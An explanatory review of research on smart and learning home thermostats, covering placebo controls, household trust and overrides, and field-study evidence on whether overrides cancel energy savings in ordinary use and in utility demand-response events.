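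Whoever explains a heating change may have an interest in whether the household overrides it. A heating-control company led the project behind the two London studies, and two energy network companies paid for it. Network companies benefit when households leave demand-saving changes alone. Participants were aware of this, and some blamed energy companies for what the heating did. Households can more easily check a claim that the house will be warm by seven than a claim that delaying the heating was good for them.

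### A control that does nothing

If people value a control they rarely use, a company could satisfy them with one that doesn't work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, even if the settings were placebos that did nothing.

Placebo controls suit heating because it responds slowly. A room may warm up after somebody presses a button only because the schedule was about to start. In the ThermoCoach study, one household received a placebo by accident. The family chose the most energy-saving schedule, but an error, possibly in the network, kept it from taking effect. They didn't realise they were still using the old schedule until the final interview, about two months later.

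In Kruusimägi's trial, the home with the highest average rating for control (4.5) had the least reliable equipment. Because of weak Wi-Fi, the system recorded temperatures there only 56% of the time, compared with 88% and 82% in the other two homes. Three homes are too few to show a pattern, but a high rating doesn't prove that the controls are working.

A control that works can also feel broken. People in the same household kept asking whether a heater was on when one of them had set it only three minutes before. The woman said she felt very much in control when the heating responded straight away, and not at all when it took a few minutes. A designer could improve her rating by making the button light up at once, even if the heater took just as long to start. That would be honest if the light meant the heater had received the command, but a placebo if it came on regardless.

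The safeguard is to show people effects they can check. After a boost, the display could show that the heater is on, the current temperature, and when the room should reach the new target. After a change to what the system has learned, it could show tomorrow's planned temperatures before and after the change. Satisfaction surveys can't replace these checks, because people would also report being satisfied with a placebo control that does nothing.

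### When do frequent overrides mean lost trust?

A household that reverses everything the heating does has probably stopped trusting it and might be better off with an ordinary thermostat. But the number of overrides alone is a poor measure of trust.

Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson (2017), in *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system*, found that people's vigilance about keeping the conditions they liked predicted overrides better than serious discomfort did. In the thesis, people made about 70% of temperature changes when they would probably have called the room somewhere between slightly cool and slightly warm. Many people seem to have turned the heating down as soon as they felt a little warm, before it could overshoot. They were working with the system, but might have interfered less if they had trusted it to stop in time.

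One ThermoCoach user kept overriding her schedule without losing any trust in it. She had accepted a suggested schedule and thought it worked well, but in the final interview she found that it let the house warm up to 83°F (28°C) at certain times. She then remembered seeing that number on the thermostat and repeatedly turning it down. Those overrides were the only sign that she trusted the schedule too much, and it hadn't occurred to her to check it.

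She suggested that the system email people who keep overriding it and offer them a better schedule. That would help when a setting is wrong, since people then tend to correct it in the same direction at about the same time of day. But if somebody cancels every kind of automatic change, including ones that match what they usually choose, a new schedule is unlikely to help. Asking them would be more informative than counting their overrides, as long as the system didn't ask every day.

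People who rarely override a system don't necessarily trust it. A Nest owner who has given up on the learning and set the schedule by hand may rarely need to override it. In Kruusimägi's trial, people checked and changed the heating less as the months passed. They may have come to trust the system, lost interest or needed less heat, since the trial ran from winter into summer.

### What would a reset do to trust?

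These studies don't show how a reset affects trust or the feeling of control. The Tariff Agent had no long-term model to erase, because its forecast depended only on the day before. The main functions of Kruusimägi's app were changing temperatures, sending feedback and announcing absences, with no command for erasing what it had learned. Households could edit a ThermoCoach schedule they regretted, but this changed only the schedule, not a learned model. Both learning versions of SmartThermo had the same reset, so comparing them can't isolate the reset's effect.

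A reset could restore trust by assuring people that a mistake isn't permanent, even if they never use it, but it could also damage trust while the thermostat is relearning. A reset control could also easily be a placebo, because people can't feel whether the system has erased what it learned from last month's guest, as they can feel whether a boost has worked.

Researchers could test whether a reset control preserves trust by giving two groups of homes the same learning thermostat and letting it learn the same mistake, with a working reset in only one group. Over the following weeks, they would need to record how much each household relied on the thermostat and how often the thermostat was right. Trust ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because households with a reset button that did nothing might report as much trust as those with a working one.

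## Do overrides cancel the energy savings?

Most people who override a thermostat want more heating or cooling, so letting them override it for comfort may undo the savings they bought the device for. Field studies differ on how much this matters. Experiments in California found no clear savings, which researchers attributed to the way people used their thermostats. Studies in Britain and Ontario found savings, although people there could also override whenever they liked.

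How much of the energy saving an override cancels depends mainly on how long it lasts. Suppose a thermostat lets an empty house fall from 20°C to 17°C for eight hours a day. Each degree takes about the same amount of energy to maintain, so this saves about 3 × 8 = 24 degree-hours of heating. If someone then keeps the house 2°C above the schedule for three hours in the evening, they use up six degree-hours, a quarter of the saving. If they instead press hold at 20°C and forget about it, they lose the whole saving every day until somebody cancels the hold.

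### What the field studies found

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised experiments in California with 18 months of meter readings. *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) presents a study of UK homes by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in Ontario of an ecobee feature that reduces air conditioning when electricity is expensive. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

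| Study | Design and sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon and colleagues | Randomised: 1,379 California households | Household electricity and gas | No clear change; rules out savings above 4.3% for electricity and 2.9% for gas |
| Park, randomised trial | 138 UK homes given a Nest, 138 without | Household gas, February to April | 5.6% saving (1.4 to 9.8%) |
| Park, matched comparison | 2,248 UK Nest owners, 2,248 similar homes | Household gas over the year | 5.8% saving (2.6 to 9.0%) |
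| Park, Seasonal Savings | About 20,000 Nest homes, half offered an extra feature | Gas for heating | 3.8% further saving (2.8 to 4.8%) |
| Blonz and colleagues | Random encouragement: 2,133 Ontario thermostats | Air-conditioner running time at peak prices | 7.3 minutes less per hour (5.0 to 9.6) |

These measurements include the effects of any changes people made to their thermostats, so they already account for overrides. A saving of about 2% of household gas is consistent with both randomised trials, in California and the UK, although their results look further apart.

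### Did overrides explain the California result?

According to the team's 2021 draft, *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans*, recruiters approached people at malls, markets and festivals, and 689 of the households that signed up were randomly offered a free Honeywell thermostat with professional installation. Of these, 503 had one installed. Owners wrote their own schedules and could change the temperature from a phone. The thermostat learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled, but not what temperatures people preferred, so the experiments did not test a learned preference model.

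In records of almost four million thermostat events from 372 of these homes, scheduled temperatures averaged 64°F for heating and 79°F for cooling, which is more economical than the 68°F and 78°F the US Department of Energy recommends. Each home averaged about 3.7 scheduled changes and 1.7 overrides a day, and people mostly used the overrides to get more heating or cooling than the schedule provided.

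Some of the largest overrides were probably part of an energy-saving routine. A few households scheduled about 55°F (13°C) in the morning, which effectively turned the heating off, and turned it up by hand whenever they got home. The records show a large override towards higher energy use every evening, but the heating had been off all day and the households hadn't needed to predict when they would be back.

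To test whether behaviour explained the missing savings, Brandon and colleagues divided the Northern California households by how they used the thermostat. Those that scheduled more changes than the median household cut their gas use by about 10%, while the rest saved nothing. The difference was much smaller when the researchers divided the households by overrides. Households that overrode less than the median saved 0.07 therms of gas a day and those that overrode more saved 0.09, but neither saving was statistically distinguishable from zero.

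A clear difference appeared only among the 10% of households that overrode most often. They used 0.41 therms a day more, over a quarter of the control group's average of 1.5, while the other 90% saved about 0.1. This suggests that a small group of frequent overriders can waste a lot of energy, but it doesn't show that ordinary overriding cancelled everyone's savings. The groups were also not random, and people who write detailed schedules may be keener to save energy in other ways.

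The Honeywell thermostat offered to make an override permanent only if the new temperature used less energy than the scheduled one. A learning thermostat could do the same, although a household that needed a warmer house would then have to correct the schedule without a prompt.

### Savings in Britain

Nest, which had a commercial interest in the results, commissioned the UK evaluation with the energy supplier Npower. The Behavioural Insights Team designed three of the four studies, and for the fourth it analysed data Nest had collected from its thermostats. However, Brandon and colleagues, who criticise most manufacturers' savings claims, describe this evaluation as an exception for its clarity and quality.

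The randomised trial compared the Nest with a programmable timer, a room thermostat and radiator valves, the most common combination in British homes. When households refused the Nest or could not be reached, the team dropped their matched partners from the control group, but the remaining homes may still have been unusually willing to accept the device. The winter saving was statistically significant, but an estimate of 4.5% that included warmer months was not. Surveys found no loss of comfort, though the sample was small.

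The study of Seasonal Savings is more informative about overrides. This optional feature lowers the temperature by fractions of a degree when people are unlikely to notice, such as overnight, and stops lowering it further as soon as somebody adjusts the thermostat. About 85% of eligible households accepted it. The 3.8% saving is an average over everyone who was offered the feature, including those who declined or interrupted it, so overrides did not cancel the saving.

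### Savings at peak prices in Ontario

The households in Blonz and colleagues' experiment already had ecobee thermostats and paid more for electricity on weekday afternoons. In August 2019, ecobee encouraged 1,319 of them, chosen at random, to switch on its eco+ features, one of which cools the house before prices rise and then lets it get warmer. A slider from 1 to 5, set to 4 by default, controls how far the temperature may move.

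Between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., the feature raised the setpoint by an average of 1.7°F (0.9°C). The air conditioner ran for 7.3 fewer minutes per hour, a reduction of 88% relative to the control group's average. Over a whole day this saved a household 22 to 29 Canadian cents.

The effect on comfort was small. While people were at home, the indoor temperature moved further from what they normally chose. This gap grew by an average of about 0.2°F over the peak hours, counting hours without detected movement as zero. In the third of homes that were occupied most often, it grew by between 0.4 and 1.0°F. The other two-thirds had no clear loss of comfort, mainly because the feature was saving energy in empty houses.

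Of the 2,133 households, 1,649 overrode their thermostats during peak hours at least once, but overrides happened on only about 5% of summer days. During an override, the estimated saving fell almost to zero, at 0.8 minutes an hour, though this estimate is very imprecise. If each override cancels the whole day's saving, a household that overrides on 5% of days still keeps about 95% of its total saving.

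The 5% figure excludes days when a hold was already running at 10 a.m., because Blonz and colleagues wanted to study reactions to the afternoon's temperatures. Before the experiment, thermostats were in hold for about 20 minutes of the average hour. The 5% figure therefore greatly understates how often households overrode their schedules, though the feature did not necessarily cause the additional overrides.

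Few households turned the feature down permanently. By January 2020, 72% still had the slider where they had first put it, and 7% had moved it to 1, which switches the feature off. Those that changed the setting were almost as likely to choose more savings as more comfort.

### How soon do people override?

Kane and Sharma's *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* uses data from 27,764 ecobee thermostats to measure the time between one temperature change and the manual change that replaces it. They counted only periods when somebody seemed to be at home throughout. The larger the manual change, the sooner it came:

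| Size of the manual change | Half had happened within: heating | Half had happened within: cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2°F (1.1°C) | 30 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 8°F (4.4°C) | 17 minutes | 18 minutes |

The figures include only changes that somebody overrode, so they don't show that half of all households override a 2°F change within half an hour. If a utility raises the setpoint by 2°F in 100 homes and ten override the change, the model suggests that about five of those ten will do so in the first half-hour.

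Kane and Sharma interpret the size of a manual change as a measure of discomfort. On that reading, people who are more uncomfortable act sooner. Impatience could also explain why people who make larger changes act sooner. Kane and Sharma note that some people wrongly believe a higher setting heats a room faster, so someone in a hurry may turn the dial further.

Their data also show that many overrides save energy. In single-occupant homes, 58% of manual changes in the cooling season and 57% in the heating season increased energy use, so over 40% in each season did not.

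### When a utility adjusts the thermostat

Overrides matter more in a demand-response event than in ordinary use, because the utility needs demand to fall at a particular time. Kane and Sharma cite a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, where up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour event.

If the saving is spread evenly over the event, the share lost is the share of homes that override multiplied by the share of the event remaining when they do. If all the overrides came after half an hour, the three-hour event, with 10% of homes overriding, would lose 0.10 × 2.5/3, or about 8% of its saving, and the eight-hour event, with 30%, would lose 0.30 × 7.5/8, or about 28%. Shorter events are one remedy. Utility Dive reports that the average event shrank from nearly three hours in 2021 to less than two and a half in 2024, and that planners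 now allow for some overrides in their forecasts.

Giving people a reason to save power also reduces overrides. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025), in *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, studied a ten-day heatwave in California in 2022, using data that included 3,274 homes whose ecobee thermostats took part in demand-response events. In the first six days, many households overrode the automatic changes, and the events raised setpoints by an average of only 0.4°F. On 6 September the state sent an alert to 27 million mobile phones, warning that the power might fail. Overrides then fell sharply, and the average increase rose to 1.1°F.

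The override button worked the same way before and after the alert, so its availability alone can't explain how much energy the events saved. But a threat of blackouts is an unusually strong motive, and it might become less effective if the state repeated it often. Households that received only ordinary requests to save electricity were already responding less by the third day.

An override also costs less than requiring people to act in the first place. For *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a Canadian utility gave three groups of households the same kind of financial reward for using less electricity during three-hour events:

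| What happened during an event | Households | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| The utility cut use automatically, and people could press a button to stop it | 177 | 26.3% |
| People had remote controls but had to use them | 184 | 4.8% |
| People had to make changes by hand | 242 | 5.3% |

The 26.3% reduction includes the effect of any opt-outs. It also covers water heaters and car chargers, which a utility can delay without making anyone cold. Electricity use rose steeply when each event ended, so part of the reduction was use shifted to later. Bailey and colleagues were interested in the timing of demand, not total energy use.

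Some households are more likely to override than others. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, a study of about 5,000 homes, identifies indoor and outdoor temperature, housing type, and the household's earlier demand flexibility events and overrides as important influences. A utility could use these factors to predict which households are likely to override and ask less of them.

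Expected energy savings can also fail to appear because a thermostat never acted on the control signal. On an electricity meter, this may look the same as an override. In two California projects that sent changing electricity prices to thermostats, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues examined both rejected control signals and opt-outs.

### Why do the results differ?

The studies made different comparisons. Blonz and colleagues compared homes with the same thermostat, with and without one feature, and measured that feature's effect when prices were highest. Brandon and colleagues compared a new thermostat with whatever the household had before, which they did not record, and measured energy use at all hours. A household that already turned its heating down at night had less to gain from a new thermostat. Park expects a Nest to save more energy when it replaces controls cruder than those in the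 trial, but did not measure this.

Default settings probably explain part of the difference too. In California, the thermostat couldn't save anything until owners set a schedule, and the savings appeared among those who scheduled most. In Ontario, people only had to switch the feature on to save energy, and most then left the slider alone, which preserved the savings.

The size of the temperature change matters because people don't override changes they don't notice. Seasonal Savings adjusts the temperature in fractions of a degree, and the Ontario feature moved the setpoint by less than 1°C on average. In the Ontario data, discomfort rose quickly just before people overrode the feature, which suggests that larger changes would lead to more overrides. With more overrides, a setting that saves twice as much energy per hour could save less overall than a milder one.

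The participants had also chosen to take part. Only 367 of the 1,319 encouraged households in Ontario activated the price feature, partly because they had to identify their electricity supplier and tariff. The low override rate may not apply to people who are less interested in their bills. In Bailey's experiment, 42% of invited households joined the automatic programme. Brandon and colleagues expect even worse results if governments require smart thermostats in households that do not want them.

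### Giving up a saving or correcting a mistake?

Suppose a thermostat's records show that somebody raised the setpoint from 18°C to 20°C. If the thermostat had lowered the setpoint because electricity was expensive, the household gave up a saving for comfort. But if it had wrongly learned 18°C from a guest, the household was correcting a mistake. Counting the extra heat as a lost saving would then treat keeping people colder than they wanted as an energy saving.

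Correcting a wrongly learned preference can also save energy. If the thermostat has learned to heat the home to 22°C but the household wants 20°C, turning it down makes the home more comfortable and lowers the bill.

Most of these datasets don't distinguish between the two kinds of override. ecobee's records show what set the previous temperature, such as the schedule, a motion sensor or a utility's event, but not why somebody changed it. Over half of the manual changes that Kane and Sharma analysed replaced a temperature the user had set earlier, so they were not reactions to automation. Blonz and Anderson could tell when an energy-saving feature or event was active, but not whether the household wanted the underlying schedule.

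Park's evaluation is the only one of these that tested a thermostat with a learned schedule, but its main outcome was gas use, which doesn't show what each adjustment was for. The SmartThermo study recorded both overrides and spending, but its groups were too small to show how one affected the other.

The timing of overrides could help explain why people make them. If a household raises the temperature only during peak-price periods, it is probably refusing a saving. If it makes the same change at the same hour on ordinary days too, the schedule is more likely to be wrong. Researchers could check by asking a sample of people for their reasons shortly after they override.
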